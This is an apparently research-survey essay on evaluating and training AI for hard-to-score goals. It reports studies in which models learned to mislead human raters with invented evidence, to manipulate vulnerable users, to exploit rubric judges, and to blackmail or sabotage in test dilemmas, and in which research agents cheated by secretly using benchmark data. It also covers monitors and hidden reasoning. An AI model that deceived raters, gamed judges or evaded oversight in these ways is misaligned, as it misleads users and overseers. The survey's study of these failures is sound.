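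Agreement between judges matters less when the result is an event that anyone can record, such as a recovery. The main drawbacks of recording such events are time and money. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts, who wanted trials with real users and continued monitoring after release. They warned that the expense limits who can do this, and that methods for testing agents over long periods remain "largely unexplored". Simulated users would be cheaper but are a poor substitute for real ones.

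Monitoring can use narrower questions, on which people agree more. In *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, Shukla (2025) had two raters mark anomalies in two weeks of records from an office assistant. Their agreement was unusually high (kappa = 0.82), but it doesn't show whether the assistant's work was good.

### What disagreement does to a score

Suppose two reviewers each pick the better of two reports 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If one reviewer's choices are used as the answer key, a perfect judge, who always picks the better report, will match the key only 80% of the time. A score of 90% would mean that the judge had learned to copy some of the reviewer's mistakes or was lucky, not that it had better judgment.

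Disagreement also makes systems look more alike than they are. If model A really does better than model B on 60% of tasks, such a reviewer will prefer A on

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

of them. Telling 56% apart from an even split takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons as telling 60% apart from one. A majority vote of three reviewers would be right about 90% of the time, for three times the cost. But voting can't remove a mistake that all three reviewers make.

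### People reward appearance

Reviewers tend to share the mistake of preferring whatever looks better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports a well-known experiment on this. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's approval, to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

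| Wrong answers that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose too, but the models barely improved at the tasks. On the reading questions, they had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. Their programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests people tried while failing the full set.

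The models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators were short of time. With an afternoon and good tests, the evaluators would have caught many of the errors. But real reviewers are often short of time too, and later work suggests that the problem did not end with those models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else well, so the average rating would hide the manipulation almost completely.

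LMArena's operators found a milder version of this problem in their users' votes. In 2024, they recalculated the ratings to adjust for the length and formatting of answers, and the ratings of several small models that gave long, heavily formatted answers fell. This kind of correction works for features that a program can count, such as headings, but not for invented evidence.

Experts with more time notice when content is weaker than presentation. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with human papers published in 2026, and experts reviewed them without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A reader who judged mostly by presentation would have thought the gap much smaller.

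Replacing a human grader with an AI one may only change which superficial qualities earn high scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one commentator's impression, but he reports that most user feedback was also negative. If he is right, users noticed problems that an AI grader would miss.

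### Practising on the leaderboard

Companies have strong reasons to want a high rating on LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some of them could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the result they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had received about 30% between them.

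Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all equally good. Suppose each rating has a random error of about 8 points. The best-scoring of 27 identical versions will then appear about 16 points better than it is. New votes after release would remove that advantage, because their random errors would be as likely to lower the rating as to raise it.

They would still let developers benefit from tailoring a model to the voters. Meta announced Llama 4 with the second-highest rating on the site, but an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rating. The version Meta released ranked around 32nd when voters tried it.

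The operators replied that any developer could test models before release, and that it isn't unfair if one company chooses to run more tests than another. They disputed several of the study's figures and pointed out that its most striking result, a gain of up to 112% from training on the site's data, came from a separate automated benchmark, not from votes. They also said Meta should have made clear that its model was customised, and they changed their rules.

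The reply is reasonable if the ratings are only meant to show what visitors like, since a company does nothing wrong by learning what they like and supplying it. But buyers also use the ratings to choose models for work the visitors never saw, and each round of private testing makes the ratings a little less informative for that purpose.

### When experts can't agree

Better experts won't always solve these problems, because on some questions there are too few experts, or they don't know the answer either. In *HealthBench*, physicians could improve on answers by models from 2024, as scored by the rubrics, but not on answers by models from April 2025.

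Research on AI safety is even harder to judge, because much of it concerns systems that don't exist yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can tell good proposals for such research from weaker ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

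At first, the researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, which is about chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any one proposal could appear. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that another researcher would match the label 77% of the time.

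According to the timetable in *TASTE*, the reviewing took about 90 hours, or roughly an hour of expert time for each pair that was kept, but each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion, and had the same doubt about the models, which couldn't search the web.

The 77% is therefore a fact about the labels as well as about people. If each pair has a better proposal, and two equally good judges make unrelated mistakes, their accuracy a follows from how often they agree, A:

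a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With A at 0.77, each judge is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 87% on TASTE. At the original 53%, each would have been right only about 62% of the time, and a benchmark built on those labels would have been almost worthless. The real accuracy could be lower than 87% if the researchers share mistakes, which is plausible because all ten came from two organisations in the same small field. The 87% figure also applies only to pairs that at least one researcher found clear-cut. On the remaining pairs, the experts provide little guidance for judging an AI's answers.

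Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people had disagreed. About 37% of the disagreements had mundane causes, such as misreading a proposal or not knowing about earlier work. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. More careful reading can fix the mundane disagreements and experiments may eventually settle the factual ones, but experiments can't settle how much novelty matters.

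The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, which by the same reasoning means it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. Most of the other models scored close to chance. But with only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable.

Part of the shortfall arose because the models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, although the instructions told judges not to. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when two proposals answered different questions. Its overall average of 60% implies that it matched the labels on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, far worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' scores on those pairs improved by 17 percentage points.

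Models released after Fable 5 did no better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best on general benchmarks for AI agents. This is hard to reconcile with the capability view, under which abilities should improve more or less together. It is consistent with the checkability view, but a test this small could easily miss a modest improvement.

### Models as judges

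Developers want AI judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. An early study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which chatbot had answered better as often as people agreed with each other. AI judges have done less well on more specialised work.

| What they judged | Two people agreed | A model and a person agreed |
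|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers (*MT-Bench*) | 81% | 85% |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | 71% | 66% |
| Safety research proposals (*TASTE*) | 77% | 60% |

The three studies used different models and counted agreement differently, so only the broad pattern matters. That pattern is the opposite of what developers would want, because AI judges would save the most where experts are scarcest.

Some of the models' faults are easy to detect. In *TASTE*, swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Evaluators can ask in both orders and average the answers, as Baig and colleagues did, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worst. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often just worked out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

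In *HealthBench*, doctors decide what a good answer needs, and a model has only the easier task of checking whether the answer includes each item. This is probably the best use of AI judges for now.

### What a rating today can't show

Human evaluation is most useful when people bring in information that the system's record lacks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give the example of a reference in a scientific paper. A real reference and an invented one can look identical, so readers can tell them apart only by searching the literature. Li, Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist.

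They also work out how often someone should check a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the chance of an error-free stretch between checks must be at least τ, the longest stretch is

L = ln τ / ln p

rounded down. With p at 0.95 and τ at 0.5, that is 13 steps. A 100-step task then needs eight checks. If each check catches and corrects 99% of faulty stretches, the work passes all eight correctly at least 96% of the time, compared with less than 1% for 100 error-free steps without any correction. But the reviewers have to be very good. If they caught only 77% of faulty stretches, the guarantee would fall to about 39%.

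Li and colleagues prove a limit on all such checking. If two cases leave exactly the same record but only one went wrong, nobody who sees only the record can judge both correctly, and adding more judges doesn't help. Their argument is about automated monitors, but it applies equally to people. For example, a bank might promise two customers a refund by Friday in identical words, then keep only one of the promises. A thousand raters reading the promises on Monday can't tell which one the bank will keep, but on Saturday one person with access to the accounts can check which customer was paid.

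Researchers have tried using later events as the labels instead. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gain citations, and the models did badly. But its creators suspect that citations are a flawed proxy for good research, so waiting for a result helps only if that result is a good measure of what is being evaluated.

Two studies by Si and colleagues show that experts' ratings of an idea can change a lot once it is carried out. In 2024, experts who read research ideas without knowing their source rated AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, spending over 100 hours on each, and other experts reviewed the finished projects. Scores for the AI ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones, and the AI ideas lost their lead. The first reviewers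 did not predict this from the text alone, and may not have been able to. Because Si and colleagues had kept the first ratings, they could check how well those ratings predicted the results, but doing so took more than 4,000 hours of work.

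## Can AI be trained towards goals that are hard to score?

A single study may be able to use thousands of hours of expert work, but training needs far more judgments. A fairly small training run might use 20,000 questions and produce 16 answers to each. If an expert spent an hour on every answer, grading them all would take 320,000 hours, or about 160 years of full-time work. Developers who want to train AI to give good advice or keep its promises therefore need a source of reward that takes less expert time, and most of their methods use a model to supply part of the reward.

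### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models as well as to test them. They had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, mostly working from a reference answer. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, a second model, GPT-4o mini, judged which criteria each answer met. The reward was

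r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a known solution, this becomes the ordinary reward for a checkable task.

Suppose a bank's rubric for a question about a refund has one criterion of each kind. The reply should say whether the bank has approved the refund (essential), explain the process (important), thank the customer (optional) and avoid promising a date the bank may miss (pitfall). A reply that does the first three but promises such a date scores 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69. A reply that only says whether the refund is approved, and promises no date, scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. Training would favour the first reply despite the pitfall criterion.

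Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher than one trained on marks the judge gave without a rubric.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
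| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone produced about two thirds of the best improvement. So experts may not have to write the criteria, but somebody still has to supply good answers. This requirement is a serious limitation for work such as AI safety research, where experts often disagree about what a good answer is.

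GPT-4o mini also judged the main comparison of the trained models, so a model that had learned to fool it would have scored well in that test too.

### Meeting the criteria and missing the purpose

Three of the same researchers were part of a team that later investigated this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The team trained small models with either GPT-4o mini or a stronger model as the judge, then had a panel of three leading models check the judge's decisions. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o mini on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

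The judges made three kinds of mistakes. They credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed the answer said something it didn't, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The panel preferred the answers of the model trained with that judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

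Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised faults. It is much easier to list what an answer about chest pain should mention than to list every way it could mislead or ramble. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This resembles the earlier theorem about omitted attributes, although the rubrics gave faults a little weight.

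The evidence is limited because the researchers ran each set-up only once, the trained models were small, and the judges that preferred the original answers were AI models rather than doctors. The link between the rubrics' weights and the decline in quality is also only a correlation. Still, HealthBench scores rose throughout training with the stronger judge, so the benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

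Developers can at least look for signs that a model is exploiting the judge that grades it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends grading the same answers with a second, stronger judge throughout training and checking whether the gap between the two judges' scores grows. The gap will grow if the model is learning to exploit the first judge, but not if that judge always scores slightly too high.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They measured how likely the model was, without seeing a rubric, to give the answers it gives when it can see one. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubrics require. With the weak judge, it peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. Developers could use the signal to decide when to stop training, but it can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

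A stronger judge can be fooled too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, describes an experiment in which a model trained with judges that reasoned before grading also fooled the stronger judge that researchers used as a check. In other experiments, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying planted biases and an automated detector.

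People still need to read whole answers without looking at the rubric. They don't have to read many, because their job is to check whether a rising score still means better answers and to add criteria when it doesn't.

### Rating advice after seeing what happens

People often rate advice too early, before they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products, while the shopper had to ask about them. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did. The shopper would be pleased with that answer at first and would discover it was false only when the television arrived.

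Their method, hindsight simulation, delays the rating. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. After a model reveals what happened, such as whether a television met the shopper's requirement, a simulated rater compares the chatbot's service with another chatbot's. The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons and tested the results with 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
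|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and, for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A company that compared these chatbots by immediate satisfaction would have found them almost equal, with the one that misled people slightly ahead.

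Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulation is inaccurate. A chatbot can earn higher ordinary ratings by making the rater too optimistic. With hindsight ratings, persuasive language can't change the simulated outcome, because the simulator isn't shown what the chatbot said.

This removes the reward for persuading the rater, but a chatbot can still exploit the simulator's mistakes through what it recommends. Suppose a bank's chatbot can recommend either of two plans for repaying a debt. The cautious plan works for 60% of customers, and the simulator estimates this correctly. The ambitious plan works for 40%, but the simulator estimates 80%. Training would teach the chatbot to recommend the ambitious plan, which it could do without saying anything false.

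The shopping experiment avoided this difficulty because the simulator could look up whether a television had 8K resolution, but there is no such record of whether a family will still be out of debt in five years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations.

*CollabLLM* (2025) applies a similar idea to conversations, rewarding a reply based on how the rest of the conversation might go. A model simulates several continuations, another procedure scores each complete conversation against the user's goal, and the reply's reward is the average score. Suppose a customer writes that a payment "looks wrong". An immediate answer might lead to conversations that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, depending on whether the chatbot guessed the right payment, for an average of 0.4. Asking which payment the customer means might lead to scores of 0.7, 0.8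 and 0.6, for an average of 0.7. The question would get the higher reward, even though a rater who saw only one reply might prefer the immediate answer.

Both methods replace a missing outcome with a model of it. That model is a surrogate and can mislead in the same ways as a practice score or a heartbeat. Somebody has to follow up with real customers and compare their results with the simulator's predictions. They have to do this again after training, because a trained chatbot will recommend the ambitious debt plan much more often than advisers did in the older records.

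When a promise has a date, the bank can base the reward on its own payment records once that date has passed, so it doesn't need a simulation.

### Good conduct in situations nobody trained for

Nobody can list every situation in which an agent might wrong someone, so developers hope for generalisation, where training on some situations improves behaviour in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved badly in 22% of these tests.

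| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples were ordinary conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, whereas in the tests the AI had to act. Despite this large difference, training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests.

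The more important difference was in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, so it improved the test score without making the model much better behaved in general. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. A model drafted each piece of advice and then revised it to match Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate in the tests was 19%. Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted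 through later reinforcement learning.

These results show that a developer can improve behaviour without scoring every kind of situation, but not that the improvement reaches all of them. Anthropic has used these techniques in all its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, including Opus 4.6, which kept Bonnie's refund. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent cheating when a model trains in environments that encourage it. An agent rewarded only for profit may have learned habits that advice about ethics doesn't change.

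Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also from Anthropic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment about the company's experience rather than the result of one experiment, but Lindsey wrote it seven months later, drawing on work with more capable models.

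The two accounts are compatible. Training on test-like dilemmas generalised poorly in Kutasov and colleagues' own experiments, and they found the better data by trying many versions. They say they don't fully understand why some of it worked. A developer who uses this method can't assume that new examples will generalise, and has to test the model in situations unlike the training.

People have to design those tests and keep them out of training. Reading the model's reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model might therefore behave well in a test for reasons that a reader can't see. In response, Lindsey's team is working on ways to monitor what happens inside the model.

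### From checkable tasks to the rest

Developers can produce almost unlimited rewards for mathematics and code, so it would be useful if training on them also improved advice, judgment and promise-keeping. The evidence that it does is indirect. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a study that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining them worked better than using either alone. This suggests that the two kinds of training can help each other, but because the open-ended questions had their own reward, it doesn't show that training on mathematics and code alone would improve advice or judgment.

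Gunjal and colleagues found that training with science rubrics also helped on questions with fixed answers. It raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% compared with training on a judge's overall marks.

Liang and colleagues' chatbot also improved outside shopping. In the shopping simulation, a program could check whether each product met the requirement. After training only on shopping, one model refused to reveal private information in 71% of cases on a standard test, compared with 62% before training and 58% after training on immediate ratings. It also made fewer things up. Training the model to be truthful about products may therefore have improved some of its other behavior, though researchers could check that behavior too.

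Recent models have become much better at freelance projects that people judge as a whole, but not at picking the better of two safety research proposals. Neither trend shows how much training on checkable tasks contributed, because developers change many other things between models. Measuring whether that training transfers to uncheckable work still requires human judges to grade the work.

### Breaking a hard judgment into easier ones

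Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise work they can't judge directly. One approach splits a hard question into easier ones. To judge whether a bank's agent treated Ana properly, a reviewer could ask what the agent promised her, whether anyone phoned at the agreed time, and whether she had accepted a different time. AI systems can answer most of these questions from records, and a person can check some of the answers.

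Another approach, called debate, has two models argue opposite sides before a judge. One might argue that the bank kept its word, and the other might point to a sentence in the transcript that shows it didn't. The judge only has to read the disputed sentence, not the whole transcript. This works if it is easier to expose a false argument than to defend one. But training rewards whichever model persuades the judge, and models can learn to persuade people of wrong answers.

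Splitting a question also leaves some of the difficulty, because someone still has to decide which smaller questions matter, as with choosing what goes into a rubric. If nobody asks whether the agent told Ana's brother about her debts, the verdict can be wrong even when every answer is correct.

Both approaches depend on different checkers making different mistakes. Suppose five AI checkers each miss 20% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss the same flaw only once in 3,125 cases. But suppose 10% of these flaws are ones that none of the checkers can recognise, because they all learned from the same data. Each checker may still miss 20% overall, but all five will miss about 10%, and adding fifty more would make almost no difference. Two debaters with the same blind spot have a similar problem, since neither will mention a flaw it can't recognise.

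Bowkis and colleagues warn against treating copies of one AI system as independent, and point out that studies also share methods and human researchers share biases. An overall safety assessment can therefore be badly wrong even if each piece of evidence is sound. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, but they learn from much of the same text. People can help by testing the whole procedure on cases where they already know the answer, including some with planted flaws.

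An experiment in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* shows how useful known answers are. Nine AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. This is a related problem, since people may have to supervise systems that know more than they do. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on correct labels. After 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data. However, the researchers needed the correct labels to calculate that score, and people don't have those labels when a judgment is too hard for them.

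### What AI researchers can do with a good measure

Good measures can make a very large difference. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, that already had public benchmarks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them on small open models, saw the scores and tried again.

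The researchers made the scores hard to game. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions. The score was the geometric mean of the progress on each benchmark, so an agent couldn't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing extremely well on the others. If a method closed 90% of the gap to a perfect result on two benchmarks and made no progress on a third, its score would be zero, while the ordinary average would be 60%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

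The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not worked on. The selected methods still helped when applied to larger models.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, though the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents could try a hundred or more methods. But a good measure provides this advantage by letting agents keep trying new methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

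Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let AI agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. For promise-keeping, this would leave people with the hardest part, which is writing cases in which a promise is vague, difficult to keep or easy to forget, and deciding what the agent owed in each one.

They would also have to watch how the agents raised the score. Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents secretly used benchmark data, and others resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, in which models sometimes cheated openly and often misunderstood the purpose of a metric. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read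 them often got the wrong idea of what the agents had done.
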